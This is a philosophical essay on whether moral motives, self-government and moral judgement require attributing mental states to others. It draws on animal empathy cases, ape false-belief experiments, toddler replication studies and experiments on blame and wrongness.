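The step from interests to mental states is open to doubt. It is in the interest of a patient under anaesthetic that the surgeon has washed her hands, although he isn't thinking or feeling anything about it. A visitor could also know that people need water, and want a patient to have some, without considering whether the patient feels thirsty.

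The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in 1998 that sympathy can work this way. In one of their examples, which Nichols discusses, Walter learns that Wendy's husband is unfaithful. Wendy doesn't know and isn't upset, but Walter feels sorry for her because of her situation. Sober and Wilson conclude that people can sympathise without having beliefs about anyone's mental states. The example is odd for their purpose, because Walter can't know that Wendy is deceived without attributing a false belief to her. The visitor who knows only that people need water fits their conclusion better.

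Nichols replies that Walter may be imagining how Wendy would feel if she found out. He also sees no evidence that anyone feels sympathy without mindreading. Children first show sympathy after their first birthday, when they probably already understand a little about other minds. But this is a fact about humans, and a different kind of creature might still be moved by another's needs alone.

### What moral desires are about

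Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, gives a reason to think that concern for others' needs is a moral concern only if it is ultimately about their minds. He builds on the work of the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who holds that people deserve praise when they do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Giving to charity is right because it helps people in need. A donor who wants to help people in need deserves praise, and a donor who only wants to pay less tax does not. Nailer looks for the difference in what the two donors want:

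1. A being has a moral motive only if it wants, for its own sake, something that makes an act right or wrong.
2. What makes acts right or wrong is others' welfare, others' autonomy or fairness to others.
3. Welfare, autonomy and fairness all involve others' mental states.
4. A being that wants something concerning others' mental states must be able to represent those states.
5. So a moral motive requires mindreading.

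Nailer argues that concern for welfare is concern for mental states. He imagines a thermostat that keeps an egg warm enough to hatch. Even if its sensor measured the temperature of the animal inside the egg, the thermostat would not be concerned about the animal's welfare. When Nailer's daughter has a fever, he too is concerned about a temperature, but only because he doesn't want her to suffer. He argues that an infection that left her unconscious and unable to feel anything would still matter because it would deprive her of good experiences.

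Autonomy involves mental states because it depends on the ability to think about a decision and make it oneself. A doctor who respects a patient's autonomy asks for consent because she wants the patient to consider the operation and decide. If she asks only to protect her licence, she isn't acting out of respect.

Fairness is a harder case. The primatologist Frans de Waal and his colleagues gave two capuchin monkeys different rewards for the same task. The monkey that got a slice of cucumber refused it after seeing its companion get a grape, and sometimes threw it at the experimenter. De Waal takes this as a sign that the monkeys have a sense of fairness. Nailer points out that the companion saw the same inequality and happily ate the grape, so perhaps both monkeys just wanted grapes.

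In Nailer's view, even a wish for equal shares would not be a wish for fairness. People who own more things generally own more atoms, but few people think the distribution of atoms is unfair, because few care about atoms. To want a fair distribution of food or money, an agent has to understand that people care about these things, and caring is a mental state.

Nailer applies the argument to three animals that Rowlands describes as compassionate: an elephant that tried to help a dying relative stand, a gorilla that carried an unconscious boy to the gate of her enclosure, and a golden retriever that saved a boy from a cougar. Nailer agrees that they were compassionate if they had desires about another's mental states. He thinks the elephant and the gorilla may have been capable of such desires, but that the dog probably wasn't. He would call an animal with these desires a basic moral agent,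 meaning that others can evaluate it as good or bad, even if it would be wrong to punish it. Such an animal is closer to what Rowlands calls a moral subject than to a moral agent in the usual sense.

Some philosophers would deny that health matters only because of its effects on experience. But even if Nailer is right about welfare, a creature might have a moral motive without wanting anything that concerns another's mind. It might instead respond to a reliable sign of what another feels, such as crying. The thermostat example doesn't rule this out, because a thermostat has no feelings. A better test would be a creature that is upset by others' crying and wants to comfort them, but has no idea that they have minds.

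### Empathy without mindreading

Monsó describes a creature of this kind. Monsó, in *Empathy and Morality in Behaviour Readers*, had already argued that an animal able to read only behaviour could be moral. In *Morality without mindreading*, Monsó defines a state called minimal moral empathy, which a creature has if:

1. it can detect distress behaviour in others, such as crying;
2. when it does, a reliable mechanism makes it catch their distress;
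3. the emotion that results is about the others' distress behaviour;
4. the emotion includes an urge to act in a friendly way towards them, for example by comforting them.

Monsó's example is Higgins, who may be a dog. Higgins sees Jane crying. He can't think about what Jane feels, but her tears and sobs make him sad. He has an urge to comfort her and is happy once she stops crying.

The third condition matters because an emotion's cause can differ from what the emotion is about. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, gives the example of someone whose hunger makes her angry with her old printer. Her anger is about the printer, not her hunger. Higgins is sad *that Jane is crying*. If her crying merely caused him to feel bad, he might only want to feel better.

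Some philosophers think that a moral emotion must involve a moral judgement, such as "This creature's distress is bad". Higgins can't make this judgement because he lacks the concepts. Monsó borrows Rowlands's idea that a creature's emotion can still *track* a proposition that the creature cannot think. An emotion tracks a proposition if the emotion must be misguided whenever the proposition is false.

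For example, a deer that fears a wolf may have no concept of danger, but its fear is misguided unless the wolf is dangerous. The deer's fear therefore tracks the proposition "This wolf is dangerous".

In the same way, Higgins's sadness is misguided unless Jane's distress is bad. If Jane is crying at a sad film, or because of a punishment she deserves, her distress is arguably not bad, and Higgins has no reason to be sad about it. But his sadness still tracks the proposition "This creature's distress is bad", much as a false belief is still a belief. People who judge that someone's distress is bad normally feel some inclination to relieve it, and Higgins's sadness gives him the same inclination even though he doesn't make the judgement.

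Tracking a proposition is not enough to make an emotion moral. A dog's hatred of the sound of a vacuum cleaner tracks the proposition "This noise is bad". Monsó replies that distress, unlike the noise, is morally relevant. But Higgins's sadness is about Jane's crying, which matters morally mainly because it is a sign of what she feels. Monsó therefore has to show that an emotion about a reliable sign of distress can be a moral motive.

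### Monsó's answers to Nichols and Cova

Nichols thinks that a creature without mindreading would forget about another's distress after leaving the scene. Monsó answers that Higgins could leave the room and still be sad that Jane was crying. This is plausible, because although a lasting motive needs a lasting object, that object doesn't have to be a mental state. People can be sad for weeks about a burned-down library, for example, without attributing mental states to it.

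Nichols rejected this possibility. He argued that people who know that signs of distress are "merely superficial" may still catch the emotion but lose the desire to help. For example, a good actor's sobs can make an audience miserable, but nobody climbs onto the stage to comfort her. Monsó replies that only a mindreader could know that the signs were superficial. Higgins has no idea that real crying is caused by a feeling, so he can't discover that an actor's crying is faked.

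Monsó also doubts that representing someone's distress makes a motive last. People upset by a tragic news report have represented the victims' distress, but they can still escape easily. They sometimes change the channel so that the report won't spoil their dinner, and soon stop thinking about the victims. Monsó accepts that something like the Concern Mechanism may explain much human altruism, and denies only that all altruism has to work that way.

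The evidence from toddlers does not settle the matter either. A child with an inborn or learned urge to give comforting things to people who cry would also hand over a doll, without attributing distress to anyone. In a study that Nichols cites, mothers recorded how their children responded when others were distressed. The children showed concern on about 9% of natural occasions at 13 to 15 months, and on 25% by around their second birthday. Roessler and Perner (2015) are more favourable, saying that children become good at helping, informing and comforting others during their second year and do so almost reliably. They note that recent researchers have seen both altruism and a complex theory of mind in this behaviour. If the two develop together, toddlers can't show whether altruism is possible without mindreading.

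Monsó's objection to Cova is that valuing someone's interests seems to mean judging that it is good to protect them. If so, Cova has not achieved his aim of separating moral action from moral judgement. Monsó replaces the judgement with an emotion. Higgins cares about Jane in the sense that her crying saddens him and moves him to comfort her. Monsó argues that if Higgins doesn't need to think "Jane's distress is bad", he doesn't need to think "Jane is distressed" either.

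The last step needs more argument. A man might be moved by his friend's unhappiness without judging that it is bad, but he would still have to notice that his friend was unhappy. Cova could therefore accept that caring is an emotion and still deny that Higgins cares about Jane, on the grounds that Higgins cares only about her crying.

### A motive or a reflex

Monsó thinks Higgins's sadness is more like a reason for comforting Jane than a mere cause, because he is sad about her crying. This is a reply to the objection that he may simply be built to respond to crying, as a thermostat is built to respond to cold. Monsó contrasts him with ants that free nestmates from a snare. The trapped ant probably gives off a chemical signal that triggers the rescue, and the rescuers probably feel nothing.

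Monsó adds that people who comfort others often feel much as Higgins does. They seldom think "This person's distress is bad" first, and someone who had to might seem callous. Higgins's empathy is also a stable part of his character that tends to do good, and on some theories that is enough to make it a virtue.

These comparisons show that Higgins has a motive and not just a reflex, but they leave open whether the motive is moral. Suppose there were a pill that stopped people from crying but left them just as miserable. Someone who cared about Jane would not give it to her. But if Higgins is sad only about her crying, the pill would remove everything he is sad about. Monsó's fourth condition gives him an urge to be friendly, so he may choose to comfort her instead. Even then, he has no reason to think comforting Jane would be any better for her than the pill.

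Nichols uses a similar example against Sober and Wilson. He imagines aliens who don't think humans have minds, but who help crying people because they find the cries unpleasant. He finds it hard to call them altruistic. But the example counts less against Higgins. The aliens may know what minds are and have concluded that humans don't have them, in which case their help is like a driver's attempts to quiet a squealing brake. Higgins has not concluded that Jane has no mind.

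### Silent and faked distress

People don't always show their suffering. If Jane hears terrible news and sits quietly without crying, Higgins will do nothing. Dogs can also see distress where there is none. In one of Simoneau-Gilbert's examples, two children shriek with joy in a lake, and the family dog jumps in to rescue them. In another, a woman called Valerie pretends to sob to see what her dog will do. He puts his head on her lap and licks her face.

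Simoneau-Gilbert concludes from such cases that distress behaviour is not always a reliable sign of distress. But these mistakes don't show that the dogs lack a moral motive. People also overlook silent suffering, and someone who gives money to a swindler with a sad story may act out of kindness. Monsó can say that the dogs' empathy in these cases is misguided but still moral.

A more revealing test is to suppose that the helper learns the truth. A kind man who found out that Valerie was pretending would stop feeling sorry for her, even if she went on sobbing. If he found out that the dry-eyed Jane was miserable, he would start to feel sorry for her. Higgins would stay sad for as long as Valerie sobbed and would not be sad for Jane until she cried, because his concern, unlike the kind man's, depends on whether someone is crying rather than whether they are suffering.

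Monsó could reply that the man also has only Jane's behaviour to go on, since he can't feel her misery. But the man treats her behaviour as evidence of how she feels, which other evidence can outweigh. This is a good reason to think that Higgins does not have the same motive as a compassionate person. It doesn't prove that he has no moral motive at all, since Monsó claims only that one simple kind of moral motive is possible without mindreading.

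### Feeling another's suffering

Simoneau-Gilbert thinks that Monsó's account is "both too minimal and not minimal enough". It is too minimal because it treats the animal's emotion as being about distress behaviour. She argues that animals can recognise that another individual is suffering, and that their empathy is about that individual. She cites an experiment in which rats could either help a cage mate in water or get chocolate. Most rats helped first, and rats that had been in the water themselves helped sooner. She argues that if animals were reacting only to unpleasant signs, they would probably try to get away.

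This is Nichols's escape argument applied to rats, and Monsó's answer to Nichols works here too. A rat might stay because it had a lasting emotion about its cage mate's behaviour, rather than because it recognised that its cage mate was suffering.

It is also unclear whether Simoneau-Gilbert's animals are mindreaders. She says they don't need a full theory of mind, so they need not understand false beliefs or what causes emotions. But she also says they believe that another individual is suffering, and believing this means attributing a feeling. Yet she allows that animals may tell emotions apart without representing them as emotions. If that is all they do, they may be little different from Higgins.

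The line between detecting distress behaviour and recognising distress may not be sharp. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen and Griem, 2026) compares nonhuman animals on several features, including registering another's affective state. An animal might register such a state well in some respects and badly in others.

Simoneau-Gilbert also thinks Monsó's account is not minimal enough, because it requires an urge to help. She imagines Liam, a four-month-old who watches his twin sister Emma cry with an ear infection. After a few minutes he becomes uncomfortable and starts to cry too. Researchers have not seen infants this young try to help anyone, but Simoneau-Gilbert thinks Liam already has access to the moral fact that Emma's suffering is bad.

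She argues that suffering is bad because of how it feels. When Liam catches Emma's suffering, he feels something like it, and so experiences what makes it bad. Because his feeling is directed at Emma, he has access to the badness of her suffering as well as his own. Like Higgins, he doesn't need the concept of badness. Newborns who cry when they hear other newborns cry don't have this access, according to Simoneau-Gilbert, because their distress is probably not directed at anyone.

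Her account helps to explain why emotional contagion might matter morally. Higgins's sadness resembles what Jane feels, so it is more than an alarm set off by her tears. But Liam is not a counterexample to the motive version, since he has no motive to help. He may also learn from his own discomfort what suffering is like without learning that Emma is suffering. To learn that, he would have to attribute the feeling to her, which is a simple kind of mindreading.

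If concern for others requires mindreading, it may require only attributing distress. Nichols and Simoneau-Gilbert reject stronger requirements, such as taking another's perspective. Monsó shows that a creature could have a lasting urge to comfort others without attributing distress to them. Whether that urge counts as a moral motive depends on whether a moral motive must be about what others feel or can be about reliable signs of those feelings.

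Higgins would be limited in either case. Monsó accepts that a creature without mindreading might be unable to refrain from an act on the grounds that it would make someone suffer. Monsó also accepts that moral agency almost certainly requires the ability to make moral judgements, so Higgins is at most a moral subject. Nobody can praise him for comforting Jane, but as Monsó says, quoting Rowlands, it is "a good thing that the world contains a subject like this".

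## Acting for reasons and foreseeing effects

Higgins comforts Jane because her crying makes him sad, and he can't ask himself whether he ought to. The visitor on the ward, who can ask such questions, may want to give the thirsty man his water, notice the wish, wonder whether it is a good enough reason to overrule a nurse, and leave the glass alone. According to the self-government version of the claim, a being that can direct its conduct in this way, and foresee how its acts will affect others, must be able to attribute mental states. Andrews sets out one argument for this conclusion based on reasons and another based on effects, and rejects both.

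### Knowing one's own reasons

The argument about reasons starts from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who in 2006 denied that animals have normative self-government, the ability to decide whether an act is justified and to act on that decision instead of on a desire. On her view, a deer can be aware of a wolf as something to run from. A hiker who meets the same wolf is also "conscious that she fears or desires the object" and that her fear inclines her to run. She can therefore ask whether her fear is a good reason to run, and may decide to stand still.

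Andrews develops this into an argument about moral agency:

1. A moral agent must be autonomous.
2. An autonomous agent acts for reasons, and must be able to recognise that it has them.
3. Reasons for acting are sets of beliefs and desires.
4. Nobody can recognise beliefs and desires without the concepts of belief and desire.
5. A being that applies those concepts to itself and others has a theory of mind.
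6. So a moral agent must have a theory of mind.

The third premise is open to doubt. If someone asks the nurse why she took the glass, she will mention the operation, not her belief about it. The visitor could likewise weigh the danger of a drink against the man's thirst without thinking about anyone's beliefs or desires. Korsgaard could reply that a visitor who only weighs facts may still be acting on whichever wish is strongest.

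The argument is also about knowing one's own mind, whereas mindreading means knowing other people's. The hiker needs to recognise only that she herself is afraid. Andrews defines theory of mind to cover both abilities. Carruthers may be right that nobody has found a creature with self-knowledge but no mindreading, though such a creature might be possible even if none exists.

### Children as moral beginners

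Andrews objects that the argument assumes a Kantian view of morality. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could count someone as a moral agent for comparing two likely outcomes and choosing the better one, even if she never considers her own reasons. A Kantian can answer that a squirrel may also compare outcomes when it chooses between two branches, and nobody holds squirrels responsible. The consequentialist will point out that the squirrel isn't comparing outcomes for others.

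Korsgaard's standard also seems too high for young children. They don't begin to understand belief until they are about four, and they miss some of its implications until middle childhood. Yet people start to treat children as moral agents once they can move about and depend less on a caregiver. Andrews thinks children enter moral life as soon as they try to shape their own behaviour, by whatever means. She also thinks self-government comes in degrees, and that this is why the law gives children a special status but still treats their behaviour as good or bad.

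A Kantian can reply that parents talk to babies long before babies understand language, and may likewise scold a two-year-old to help him become responsible, which doesn't show that he already is. The disagreement is partly about whether scolding is blame or training. Korsgaard's standard is too strict if a three-year-old who hits his brother deserves a little blame, but it survives this objection if he only needs training.

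Adults don't seem to meet the standard very often either. Besides Haidt's finding, Andrews cites research by Marc Hauser and his colleagues in which adults answered trolley problems, such as whether someone may let a runaway trolley kill one person to save several, and made up justifications afterwards. A Kantian could answer that the ability to consider one's reasons is enough. Andrews replies that most people would then be failing in their moral obligations most of the time. But a Kantian need not accept this, because a kind person with no cause to question a good habit isn't failing in any obligation by not questioning it.

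### Simpler kinds of self-direction

Andrews suggests that a being could direct itself without thinking about its own beliefs and desires. She uses the philosopher John Christman's general definition of autonomy, on which autonomous people act from considerations and desires that belong to their authentic selves and don't simply come from outside. She proposes that a being meets the first half of this definition if it can tell intentional acts from unintentional ones. It would then recognise, at least implicitly, that an agent is responsible for some acts and not for others.

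Andrews proposes that to have an authentic self, a being must be able to change itself deliberately. It could do this by reasoning, but also by forming new habits or learning to control its emotions. Orangutans sometimes place themselves a few inches from another individual to watch what it is doing, then try it themselves. Some researchers think that apes practise to get better at things. Andrews acknowledges that ape researchers have not directly studied whether apes try to improve themselves.

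A Kantian will not accept either substitute. An ape that practises a technique wants to get better at it, and an ape that learns to hold its temper may only want to avoid a beating. In both cases the ape acts on the stronger of two desires without asking whether it ought to. According to *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, Korsgaard holds that Harriet Smith, in Jane Austen's *Emma*, does not act autonomously, because she lets Emma Woodhouse guide her instead of following her own principles. Harriet can presumably work out what other people think and want. If she still isn't autonomous, an ape that merely wants to do what its group does isn't autonomous either.

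### Unwilling and unable

Experiments have tested whether apes can tell intentional acts from unintentional ones. Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, compared how chimpanzees reacted to a person who refused to give them food and one who was willing but unable to. Without any training, the chimpanzees produced more behaviours towards the unwilling person and left the testing station earlier. Human infants behave similarly. In Behne, Carpenter and colleagues' *Unwilling versus unable*, an adult handed toys to infants but sometimes teased them with a toy or accidentally dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when the adult was unwilling, but six-month-olds showed no sign of telling the difference.

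*Do Chimpanzees Know What Others Can and Cannot Do?* (Vonk and Subiaul, 2009) reports a less favourable result. Seven chimpanzees could beg for a tray of food from either of two people, one with hidden legs and the other with hidden arms. In one condition a person needed legs to push the tray across the floor, and in the other a person needed arms to hand it over. The chimpanzees preferred the person with hidden arms in both conditions. Four further experiments varied cues such as how close the people were and whether they were touching the tray. Once these cues could no longer help, the chimpanzees chose at random.

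Andrews objects that the people weren't really incapable, since they could have moved around the barriers. The task also seems to differ from the one in the earlier experiment, where chimpanzees only had to see what a person was trying to do. Vonk and Subiaul's chimpanzees had to work out which limbs a job requires. So the negative result counts more against chimpanzees' understanding of bodies than against their understanding of intentions.

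The positive result also has a weakness, because people who refuse to hand over food move differently from people who fail to. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment that avoids this problem. A person feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food some metres away. The chimpanzee usually rushed to the second bucket first. But if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from the same direction, or someone had just thrown the person a clipboard that fell short, the chimpanzee stayed where it was for longer. The person made the same movement each time, so the chimpanzees probably took account of why the person stood up.

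These experiments support Andrews's view that chimpanzees recognise intentional action, but they help her less against the self-government version. Attributing an intention to someone is already mindreading in the broad sense. Andrews has given a reason to think that self-direction doesn't require the concept of belief, but it may still require some simpler understanding of minds. Recognising that someone else is acting on purpose is also different from examining one's own purposes.

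### Chimpanzees that change their minds

More recent work comes closer to what Korsgaard had in mind. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees evidence about where a reward was, and then conflicting evidence. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* gives a shaken box as an example of a weak clue and a direct view of the treat as a strong one. The chimpanzees kept their first belief when the new evidence was weaker and changed it when the new evidence was stronger.

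The researchers argue that the chimpanzees think about evidence, rather than simply being more affected by strong evidence. In comments quoted by ScienceAlert, Schleihauf says that the chimpanzees also changed their minds when something defeated the reason for their belief, and takes this to show that they are aware of why they believe things. If a chimpanzee drops a belief because the clue behind it turns out to be worthless, it must in some way have kept track of the connection between the clue and the belief.

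This looks like treating a ground as a ground, which Korsgaard thought only rational animals could do. But she was writing about grounds for *action*, and the chimpanzees were considering grounds for a *belief* about food. A chimpanzee can wonder which box to open without ever wondering whether it should take the food. The experiment makes it harder to deny that apes reflect at all, but a Kantian could still deny that they reflect on what they want.

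### How others will respond

The argument about effects is closer to consequentialism. A moral agent needs some idea of how its acts will affect others, and those effects often depend on how others respond. If the visitor tells the patient that the nurse is cruel, the patient may refuse his medicine the next time she brings it. According to the argument, the visitor has to consider what the patient will believe about the nurse to foresee that.

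Andrews connects this argument with a theory about human evolution, the social intelligence hypothesis. On one version, our ancestors developed the concepts of belief and desire because they lived in large groups, where predicting and manipulating others was an advantage. Andrews replies that people seldom need these concepts to predict one another. If nobody had a theory of mind, people could still foresee the everyday consequences of their acts, and would struggle only when someone behaved strangely.

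But strange cases matter a good deal in morality. People who have made a mistake or been deceived often do unexpected things, and they also most need others to understand them. Some important effects never show up in behaviour either. A patient who overhears an insult may feel humiliated and still take his medicine as usual. Someone who could predict everything he would do, but had no idea that he felt anything, would not know that the insult had hurt him.

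Andrews also argues that children learn norms before they acquire a theory of mind, or at the same time. She thinks people look for someone's beliefs when that person does something odd, and that to find it odd they must already have some sense of how people ought to behave. If so, some moral knowledge does not depend on theory of mind. But being surprised is different from recognising a broken rule. A visitor may be surprised that the nurse has cleared the trays at seven instead of six without thinking anyone has done wrong.

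Andrews's example from chimpanzees is more convincing. In the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups. A driver forces the prey in one direction, a blocker herds it, a chaser climbs after it and an ambusher cuts off its escape. Drivers and ambushers rarely make the catch, and usually get about a third as much meat as those that do. But an ambusher that correctly anticipates both the prey and the other hunters gets as much as a captor. Andrews thinks that the group expects its members to share meat this way and that each individual enforces the expectation.

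Andrews answers the objection that such rules are mere conventions, like etiquette, by questioning whether anyone can clearly separate conventions from morals without first adopting a moral theory. A ban on chewing gum in class looks like a convention, but it also protects people from sticky shoes. She concludes that an ape could know its group's norms, want to follow them and control itself to follow them better. Such an ape would be at what the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg called the conventional stage of moral development, where many adults remain. She claims only that lacking a theory of mind would not rule out apes being moral agents, and doesn't claim to have proved that they are.

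### Apes and false beliefs

Apes may understand more about beliefs than Andrews assumed in 2013. By then they had failed every false-belief test. In *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe* (2008), competing chimpanzees took account of what a rival knew or didn't know, but not of what it falsely believed. Six-year-old children took account of both. In *A competitive nonverbal false belief task for children and apes* (2009), children worked out from a competitor's false belief which container held a reward, but apes did not. In one version of the test, however, when the competitor had a false belief, the apes looked more often at the container they hadn't chosen, as if they were unsure.

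Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, measured only where apes looked. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans sipped juice while they watched films of a man quarrelling with someone in a King Kong suit. In the first experiment, the man saw King Kong hide in one of two haystacks. King Kong then moved to the other haystack, either while the man watched or after he had left. In both versions, King Kong ran away while the man was gone. When the man came back and walked down the middle towards the haystacks, an eye-tracker recorded which haystack the apes looked at first.

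The researchers tested 40 apes, of which 30 looked at either haystack as the man approached. Twenty of them looked first at the haystack where he wrongly believed King Kong to be. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In a second experiment, King Kong stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes. Of the 22 apes that looked at a box, 17 looked first at the correct one, a result much less likely to occur by chance. The 29 apes that took part in both experiments looked first at the correct place significantly more often than at the other.

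The apes could have passed by following a simple rule, that people search for things where they last saw them. About three years later, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tried to rule this out with 47 apes in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They first showed each ape one of two cloth barriers that looked the same from a distance. One was opaque, and the other was see-through up close. Every ape then watched the same film, in which a man hid behind such a barrier while King Kong moved an object and then took it away.

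If the apes used their own experience of the barrier, only those with the opaque one should have expected the man to search in the old hiding place. Their first looks showed no such difference. But the apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the old hiding place than at the other box, while those that had seen through it did not. This partly replicates the earlier result. It suggests that apes use what they have seen themselves to work out what someone else can see, which is more than following a rule about behaviour. They could still be tracking only where the man last encountered the object, as in Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind.

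*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* adds evidence from how apes help people to the evidence from where they look. Experiments from 2025 are less encouraging. Luke Townrow and Krupenye found that bonobos pointed to hidden food more often when a human partner didn't know where it was. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that training had already taught the bonobos that a person who saw the food being hidden would hand it over without pointing, so they may have learned when they needed to point to get food without thinking about what their partner knew. In *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?*, chimpanzees twice failed to use a competitor's preferences to choose the right prey on a screen, though the researchers suggest that the stakes may have been too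 low or the images not striking enough.

Inferring one social ability from another is also risky. According to Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence*, researchers tracked 48 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans for 18 months and found that an ape's performance on one social task did not correlate with its performance on others. In humans, such skills develop together. An ape that anticipates that someone will search in the wrong place may therefore be no better than other apes at the abilities Andrews counts towards autonomy, such as learning from others or restraining itself.

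### What toddlers expect

Nailer describes a review of 77 reports on standard false-belief tests, which found that children answer correctly half the time at three years and eight months. The looking-time studies seem to show that much younger children understand false beliefs. By 2018, Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues had counted more than 30 published studies that supported this. But a 2019 review found that the larger, later studies showed much smaller effects, and that researchers may have left negative results unpublished.

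The test on which Krupenye and colleagues modelled theirs has replicated poorly. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and two colleagues reported that two-year-olds look towards the place where a mistaken person is about to search. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the study with 160 children aged 24 to 26 months and found no evidence that the children anticipated what the person would do at all. Southgate and Gergely Csibra, two of the original researchers, took part in the replication. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, 25-month-olds showed no preference on one measure and a preference for the wrong door on another.

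If toddlers don't anticipate anything in this test, we can't tell from their looks what they think about beliefs. The apes did look ahead, so the failures with toddlers don't undo the ape results, but they are a reason to repeat the ape studies in more laboratories. The failures also weaken one possible defence of the self-government version, that toddlers who seem to direct themselves already have the full concept of belief.

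### Perner's levels and Nailer's ages

Nailer thinks this concept matters for only one kind of moral agency. He relies on the psychologist Josef Perner, who distinguishes three levels of mental representation. A young infant has *primary representation*, which is like a general's sand model of where the troops are now. A toddler acquires *secondary representation*, which is like a second model for trying out an attack, and can keep the two apart. With *metarepresentation*, the child also understands that a model stands for something and may represent it inaccurately.

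Two signs of secondary representation appear in the second year. Between about 12 and 18 months, children begin to pretend, for example that a banana is a telephone. Most pass the mirror test at around 18 to 21 months. In this test, researchers secretly mark the child's face and watch whether she touches the mark after looking in a mirror. To pass, she has to combine a view of herself from outside with her own view of the world.

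Nailer revises one part of this scheme, Perner's claim that representing the actual world comes first and that other uses of representation build on it. He points out that infants already have desires, which represent situations that do not yet exist. In his view, toddlers gain the ability to pass content from one model to another. This explains why a toddler building a tower of bricks may want to build it *by herself* and be furious when someone helps, whereas an infant wants only the tower.

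The same ability lets a child want something for someone else. She can model how her father feels and form desires about those feelings. Nailer doubts that younger infants can do this. A baby who smiles back at her father may feel joy without representing any joy as *his*. She may know that a blueberry is in his closed hand because she watched it go there, but she has never watched a pain move from her hand to his. A child who wants her father's pain to stop doesn't need metarepresentation, however, because she doesn't have to think of pain as representing anything.

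Nailer concludes that basic moral agency, the ability to act on desires about others' mental states, begins at around 18 months. He accepts that this is a lower limit, since passing the mirror test doesn't show that a child cares about anyone. He thinks great apes, dolphins and elephants may have basic moral agency too, because some of them pass the test. But nobody can fairly expect a basic moral agent to justify what it does.

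That expectation applies only to *flexible* moral agents, who can be guided by moral reasons and can try to become better people. Nailer thinks they must be able to judge that an act is desirable, which requires thinking of the act as the object of a desire, even one that nobody has. They therefore need metarepresentation. He concludes that only humans are flexible moral agents, from about the age of three and a half at the earliest. He wrote in 2022 that he knew of no research in which an animal had passed a false-belief test, overlooking the experiments that Krupenye and colleagues published in 2016. He would probably explain those results by simple rules about behaviour, as he does the results of the infant studies.

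Nailer finds further support for this age in a version of "Simon says", in which children had to obey a toy elephant and ignore a toy bear. Children just over three obeyed both, while those a few months older got 76% of trials right. He thinks that to ignore the bear, a child must believe she ought to suppress her desire to obey it. But a low-ranking chimpanzee will leave food alone when a dominant one can see it, and the chimpanzee seems unlikely to be judging its own desires. The younger children may have known what to do but been unable to stop themselves from obeying the bear.

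Nailer and Andrews therefore disagree about what it takes to improve oneself. Suppose a three-year-old who has often hit her brother learns to walk away when she is angry. Andrews would count this as self-government even if the child never thinks about her anger. For Nailer, it becomes moral improvement only when the child can judge that sparing her brother is more desirable than hitting him, and can let that judgement change what she wants.

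## Judging what others do

A girl who can judge that sparing her brother is better than hitting him can presumably also judge him when he hits her. According to the judgement version of the claim, a moral agent must be able to judge conduct, and judging conduct requires attributing mental states. Each part needs its own defence, because someone could accept the second and still deny the first.

### Sugar or poison

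The psychologist Liane Young and her colleagues study moral judgement with stories that separate what a person believes from what happens. *Mind attribution is for morality* (Young and Waytz, 2013) gives one of these stories in full. Grace is touring a chemical factory with a co-worker and pours coffee for them both. She spoons powder from a nearby container into her co-worker's cup. The powder is either sugar or poison, and Grace believes it is whichever one the label indicates, but the label may be wrong.

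| | The powder is sugar | The powder is poison |
|---|---|---|
| Grace thinks it is sugar | Nothing happens, and Grace has done nothing wrong | The co-worker dies by accident, and people mostly excuse Grace but still blame her a little |
| Grace thinks it is poison | Nothing happens, but people condemn Grace for trying | The co-worker dies, and people condemn Grace |

People almost always judge the failed poisoning worse than the accidental one, although only the accident kills anyone. Tsoi and Young (2018) add in *Moral reasoning* that people often judge a failed attempt as wrong as a successful one.

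A desire can count against someone even when it makes no difference to what happens. In another study that Young and Waytz describe, Bill's wife is having an affair with his best friend, Frank. Hijackers take over their plane and order Bill to shoot Frank, threatening to kill both men and the other passengers if he refuses. Bill shoots him. Participants judged the killing more wrong if Bill wanted Frank dead than if he had forgiven Frank and was horrified by the order.

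### Wrongness and blame

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) reports experiments on what people take into account when they judge wrongness and when they judge blame. It introduces them with the example of Hal and Peter, who both drive home drunk from a bar in Massachusetts. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while Peter hits a girl playing in the snow and faces at least two and a half years in prison. They seem to have acted equally wrongly, but few people would give them the same punishment.

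In one of Cushman's stories, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. Versions of the story differ in whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will burn it, and whether it does. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was in stories like this, and another 160 rated how much blame the person deserved. The person's beliefs accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings of wrongness, their desires for 21%, and the outcome for 3%. For blame, beliefs accounted for 50%, desires for 13%, and the outcome for 22%.

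Cushman thinks it makes sense that belief matters more than desire. Someone who serves a guest a cake she believes is poisonous does wrong even if she has no wish to harm the guest, but she does nothing wrong if she only hopes the cake is poisonous and doesn't believe it is.

In later experiments, people assigned less blame to someone who tried and failed to cause harm if the harm then happened for another reason than if it didn't happen at all. This is strange if people simply add up bad intentions and bad results. Cushman suggests that people use two competing processes. In one, they start from an act and examine the mental states behind it. In the other, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. If Cushman is right, people already have a way of blaming one another that begins without mindreading.

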